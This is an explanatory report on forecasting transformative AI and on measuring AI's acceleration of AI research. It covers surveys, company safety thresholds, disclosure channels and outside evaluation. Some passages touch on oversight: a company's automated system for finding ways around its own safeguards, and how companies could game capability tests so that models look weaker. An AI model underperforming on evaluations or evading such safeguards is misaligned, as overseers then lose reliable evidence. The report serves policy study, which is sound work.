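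An older survey avoided labels such as AGI and asked when AI could do given shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defined transformative AI as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, but its questionnaire did not use the term. In 2018, 164 people at three AI conferences completed it. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks and gave even odds that it could do half within ten years, 90% within 25 and 99% within 50. People at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the two general conferences, so the results depend partly on where respondents were recruited.

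The first of these dates, 2028, is close, but nobody has a list of all paid tasks to check it against. Surveys of use can't replace such a list because their results reflect adoption as well as ability. For example, AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but it may have been able to help with more.

### Three versions of one mathematical milestone

The mathematical results of 2026 provide a rare chance to compare several wordings with what happened.

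| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem? (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Median of about 2054 | Happened in 2026 |
| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040? (LEAP, 2025) | 60% | Happened in 2026 |
| When will an AI "operating independently" solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal? (Metaculus, June 2026) | Median of December 2035 | Not yet met |

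In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares the researchers' forecast, which comes from a later survey in the AI Impacts series, with what happened. The forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, had himself given AI a 7% chance of succeeding by the end of 2027.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is a question on a website where volunteers forecast events and later receive a score. It had only 17 forecasters. Its resolution criteria have three main clauses:

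- **The problem.** The AI must solve "a Millennium Prize Problem" or show it to be undecidable. The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem are both on the list, so AI has met this clause.
- **Independence.** The Riemann proof fails here because Alpöge guided Claude for months. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, a judge would need to know what people contributed, and would also have to decide whether choosing the problem counts as help.
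- **Publication.** The proof must appear "in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal". Journals can take years over a long proof, and this clause would have excluded even Perelman, who never submitted his papers to one.

The forecast of 2035 therefore depends partly on what journals do. An AI that met all three clauses would not show that society had been transformed, because mathematics does not require laboratories, factories or patients.

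Metaculus also has questions on "weak" and "strong" AGI, which define each by a set of abilities. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates fell from about 50 years away to about five, measured from 2025, even for a version that requires robotics. Because the wording stayed fixed, the drop is better evidence of a change of opinion than a comparison between separate surveys.

### What researchers expect to see first

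A forecast date alone doesn't show which signs the forecaster is relying on. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. The interviewees mentioned coding more than any other sign. Seventeen described a path in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then handles parts of research alone, and finally runs whole research projects. One said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research.

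Only four participants mentioned time horizons. They described a progression from tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. METR's 50% horizon reached about a working week little more than a year later, but it was measured mostly on software tasks that a program can score, so it only partly matches what they described. Some participants also mentioned work getting faster, usually as a personal impression. One expected future tools to make coding five times faster.

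People at AI companies were generally more willing than academics to believe that automated research could lead to explosive progress. They may know more about unreleased systems, or people who expect such progress may be more likely to join these companies. The sample can't separate these explanations, since only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve the most capable research systems for internal use. If that happens, outside forecasters would miss the sign that most participants expected to see first.

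Forecasters can also say how much a given sign would change their minds. METR (2025) described a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, so that as much progress as occurred from 2018 to 2024 would take only two years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

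The rise from 8% to 18% multiplies the odds by about 2.5. By Bayes' rule, this means the forecasters considered success on month-long projects about 2.5 times as likely if progress triples as if it doesn't. That is moderate evidence, weaker than one might expect from a sign so close to automated research. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the pace of progress has roughly doubled so far.

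### Forecasts against outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute held a large tournament in 2022 on long-term risks, including those from AI. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that, among 169 participants, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Language models scored much higher on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than either group had predicted. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most.

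More recent forecasts have a mixed record. The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed made good forecasts for most tests, while LEAP's panellists were often too cautious.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult problems with known answers, end of 2025 | 40% (survey of 421) | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults, end of 2025 | 88% (survey of 421) | 80.9% |
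| Cybench, security competition tasks, end of 2025 | 62% (survey of 421) | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of LEAP) | 94% by September |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (LEAP superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

The FrontierMath rows show how much forecasts depend on who makes them. Most LEAP forecasters expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than the median forecast in AI Digest's survey for the end of 2025. Many of that survey's 421 respondents had found it through AI Digest's own website, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A group that expects such rapid progress will look accurate in any year when AI improves quickly. Even so, the group's median forecast for revenue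 was about half the actual figure.

Todd traces his own low forecasts to two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old pace and the new one in case the faster pace didn't last. He also thought about gains in percentage points. On the S-shaped curve that most test scores follow, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will make a forecast that is far too low.

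LEAP's superforecasters appear to have adjusted their forecasts. In spring 2026, their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Both dates may be too late, because if the 80% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 3 hours 6 minutes in early May, it passed eight hours around October 2026.

Some forecasts have instead predicted faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Kokotajlo and others, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that events are moving 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, an event predicted for two years after publication would take 27 to 34 months. This is a self-assessment, but Todd also ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. He finds that AI companies' leaders were slightly too optimistic,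 and that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Forecasters agreed that AI would not have large effects on output or employment by 2026, and Todd judges that they were right. The fact that they underestimated test scores is therefore no reason to bring every forecast forward by the same amount. Some outcomes also remain disputed after the event. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits an earlier prediction about whether AI could write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. It calls the prediction ambiguous because AI proved more than a dozen open results, but readers doubted that AI could explain them well enough for a journal.

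### No track record for a one-off event

Nobody has a track record of forecasting transformative AI, because it has never arrived. A good record of forecasting next year's AI test scores is only partly relevant. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as people who expected this later. Many of the disagreements between the two groups are about what high scores will lead to, and questions about benchmark scores can't settle that.

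Large panels also contain fewer independent opinions than their size suggests, because the members read the same papers, news and company announcements. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.3, averaging 339 experts is about as good as averaging three independent ones. When many experts change their forecasts together, they may all be reacting to one event. In November 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. If several experts change their minds after the same week of mathematical proofs, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the proofs themselves.

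AI forecasters could make surveys faster and cheaper. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament in August, and that the Forecasting Research Institute had found them statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents, but the tournament's scores are public. An agent could update hundreds of forecasts on the day a new model or productivity figure appears, whereas the LEAP forecasts of AGI predate the autumn's mathematical results. However, agents that share a language model are likely to share its mistakes, so running a thousand copies would add few independent opinions.

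## Keeping an indicator comparable, public and tied to decisions

Metaculus's AGI forecasts can be compared across years because the wording of the questions has not changed. Most other indicators have changed. METR has replaced many of its tasks, OpenAI has revised how it judges its agents' success, and Epoch AI has removed a solved problem from its list. Such changes often improve a measure, but they make it hard to tell how much of the difference between two readings comes from changes in AI.

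### Definitions, schedules and archives

Suppose a company reports that AI leads 26% of its research hours. The next year, it decides that a task still counts as AI-led if a person stepped in once. This raises the published share to 41%, although AI does the same work as before. A stricter definition can also hide a real increase. If the share under the old definition had risen to 41%, but the company stopped counting tasks whose final result a person had rewritten, the published figure could stay at 26%.

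The company can remedy this by calculating both versions for the same period and publishing them together. One overlapping year may not be enough, because the gap between the two versions will probably shrink as AI improves and people step in less often.

A fixed schedule stops a company from choosing a flattering moment to test, but short intervals can make the tests less thorough. Anthropic's first safety policy required a round of tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late, and it later extended the interval to six months because the deadlines favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. Long intervals are also risky, because abilities can grow a lot between tests. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 1.8-fold in three months, 3.2-fold in six and tenfold in a year. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be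 too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s.

An archive of past goals lets readers check them against results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that the company has met or changed. One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as outside participants in its bug bounty programme. The page gives the original target date, 1 January 2027, and the date Anthropic considered the goal met, 6 October 2026.

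Whoever decides whether an indicator has reached a threshold should not benefit from the result. OpenAI defined its research-intern milestone and also decided that it had met it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the employee responsible for the safety policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The likely direction of bias depends on how a company uses the result. A company looking for investors benefits from a high reading, while one that has promised costly safeguards above a threshold benefits from a low reading.

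### Cotra's proposal and three channels

Companies usually publish test scores when they release a model. The choice of date can therefore distort the trend, as with Mythos Preview, and the trend leaves out models kept in-house. According to Mogensen and Stockton, Cotra wants companies to publish their highest internal scores for abilities such as cybersecurity and software engineering on a fixed schedule, for instance every three months.

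Mowshowitz notes that the estimated acceleration at Anthropic rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once recent unreleased models were included. Scores from the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. For such scores to be comparable, companies would also have to agree on the version of each test and how much computing a model may use on it.

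Companies may be less willing to share data on other matters, such as productivity gains and incidents in which their own models misbehaved. Cotra considers three channels for sharing such data.

She prefers **public release**. Researchers are still working out which indicators matter, and she thinks they need an open scientific discussion to interpret them. She doubts that a small agency with few technical staff could read the evidence quickly enough, or raise an alarm that the public would believe. She compares this to COVID-19, when governments would have found it much harder to contain the virus if nobody else had seen the data.

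**A third-party aggregate** would give the public an industry-wide figure without naming companies. Cotra doubts it would keep each company's data secret, because there are so few companies. If three companies report an average of 40%, the one that reported 26% knows the other two average 47%. An average can also hide the most worrying case. If AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast at two companies and three times as fast at another, the average is only about 1.7. Still, an aggregate would show a trend, and a company would be less afraid of being singled out for reporting first.

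**Confidential reports to government** could let regulators see details that companies would never publish. They would work much as they do in banking, where a central bank can require private information to assess risks to the financial system. Chan and colleagues recommend them for several measures, including how companies divide their computing power and how AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, and suggest that governments could publish industry-wide totals. In METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, the company said its redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers. If so, full publication could bring forward the change that the indicators are meant to warn of.

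Cotra's case is stronger for summary figures, such as a test score or a measure of acceleration, than for training data and research plans, because summary figures reveal little about a company's methods. Companies could publish the summary figures and give the details to a regulator. Outside researchers could then discuss the trend while the regulator checked the numbers.

Outside evaluators offer another way to check private evidence. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The terms matter a good deal, as METR's work with the company in 2026 shows:

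- For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks and ten business days of access to the model. METR (2026) wrote the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.
- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but made no redactions.
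- In the November assessment of acceleration, Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether its findings depended on what was missing.

The November terms are the most useful to readers. If a company vetoes a review outright, the public may never learn that the review existed.

### What laws and company policies require

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act build on safety frameworks like Anthropic's.

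California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. From 2027, that office must publish anonymised, combined information about safety incidents. New York's law, due to take effect in 2027, has similar aims. The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators. As enacted, none of these laws requires companies to publish their best internal scores or the share of AI research that AI does.

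Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further in some respects. It commits Anthropic to a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. If Anthropic finds that it is using such a model internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

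But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic issued five versions of it between February and July 2026. The July version was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. The policy requires a full outside review only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can also request such a review.

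### Thresholds for AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with thresholds for AI's ability to do AI research. Reaching a threshold is supposed to trigger extra precautions. The table paraphrases Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Threshold | A way to measure it |
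|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Give AI a representative sample of whole projects and compare results and costs |
| Anthropic | Progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as without significant AI help, plausibly because of automation, and likely to accelerate further | Compare growth in a capability index before and after, then estimate the effects of staff and computing power |
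| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Compare teams that have AI with teams that have extra engineers |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | Time how long it takes to make a gain in ability that was fixed in advance |
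| Google DeepMind | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Use the same index method, with a stated historical period |
| Google DeepMind | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Give AI the complete work of several teams |

Anthropic defines twice the normal rate of progress as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective computing grows 9-fold. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9, so the threshold is an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold (2 × 9).

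OpenAI instead defines its "High" threshold by comparing AI with extra staff. Redwood Research points out that doubling a company's staff is much less useful than making everyone work twice as fast. A company could therefore reach "High" long before its overall progress doubled.

Anthropic has changed the wording of its threshold several times. In February 2026, the policy set the threshold at compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but an April version ruled out that reading. The distinction matters because Kwa's uplift estimate of 2.5 would easily meet a threshold of doubled productivity, but not one of doubled overall progress.

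In July, Anthropic excluded from its threshold cases in which AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year and still do, but would now rise by only 5 without AI. AI has doubled what the rate would otherwise be, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend is poor evidence of that.

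This is a sensible reason, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the new threshold. But the change took effect only a week before 15 July, the date for which METR reviewed the company's verdict. Publishing the result under both the old and new wordings would have shown whether the change affected it.

The verdicts that followed were very close:

- In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. From figures in the private version of the report, METR calculated 1.97, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models of 15 July had not crossed the threshold.
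- On 6 November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's public assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.
- On 9 November, Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.
- On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

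Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Including expectations lets Anthropic act before lagging evidence arrives, but outsiders can't check its conclusion without the forecasts behind it, and Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models. The measured acceleration is also uncertain. METR's interval for it was about 1.3 to 3, as Mowshowitz reports, and the policy doesn't specify how sure Anthropic must be that the true value is at least 2.

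### Automatic triggers

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and comprehensive logs of AI development, checked with the help of AI. It doesn't call for a general pause, but Anthropic promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. The delay would last until the company can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. As of its November filing, Anthropic was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

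The first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but the February 2026 rewrite dropped that commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats this as a matter of trust, because the company abandoned promises that others might have relied on. Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

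Automatic triggers are valuable because a company accepts them before it knows how burdensome they will be. If it can reconsider once the burden is clear, other companies and governments can't rely on the promise. But a trigger written years in advance may respond to the wrong thing. Anthropic once planned stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and adapt on their own. By October 2024, it had concluded that the level of ability it first specified didn't require them. That decision would have been more convincing from an outside judge, because relaxing the rule also saved Anthropic work.

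Sarma and colleagues observe that no single AI milestone has changed policy dramatically, but nobody had tied milestones such as examination results or record test scores to a decision in advance. The triggers they recommend, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks, would require planners to revise assumptions of slow progress, without dictating a particular law or a pause.

As of December 2026, it is unclear whether even these triggers have been met. Greenblatt's estimates for software tasks that are easy to check suggest that AI's time horizon passed several weeks early in the year, but METR's broader tests put the 50% time horizon at about one week. The other trigger is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. At Anthropic in August, this had been met if collaborating with AI is enough, but not if AI must lead the work.

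Sarma and colleagues would also choose the trigger to suit the decision. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for evidence from the job market, though governments need years to set up the programmes. A reasonable compromise is for crossing a threshold to trigger a review automatically, without fixing the response in advance. For example, a government could require a named official to publish a decision, with reasons, within 30 days.

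### Measures that become targets

Once a decision depends on a measure, people have a reason to influence the result. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Sarma and colleagues give the example of LM Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, where Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that was tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the one it released. OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not been told, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

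Safety thresholds give companies the opposite incentive, to make AI look weaker. A company can do this without falsifying anything, by testing a model with poor instructions or giving it only one attempt. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, though it thought the effect was small. Measures based on internal records could be manipulated too. If a threshold depended on the share of research that AI leads, a company could lower the figure by requiring human approval for every task, even if the reviewers never rejected anything.

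Using several measures makes an indicator harder to manipulate and also reduces honest errors. Suppose each of three measures detects a real acceleration 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, requiring at least two to signal an acceleration raises detection to about 90% and cuts false alarms to about 10%. If all three rely on the same benchmark, their errors will tend to coincide, and most of the improvement will disappear. Tests kept by an outside organisation, records of computing use and staff surveys would be a better combination.

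Disagreement between measures is also useful. Chan and colleagues suggest looking at AI's part in high-stakes decisions together with the defects people later find in its work, since a rise in both would be more worrying than a rise in either alone. If a company reported that AI led no more of its research than a year earlier, but its agents used ten times as much computing power, an auditor would have good reason to check how the company had classified the work.
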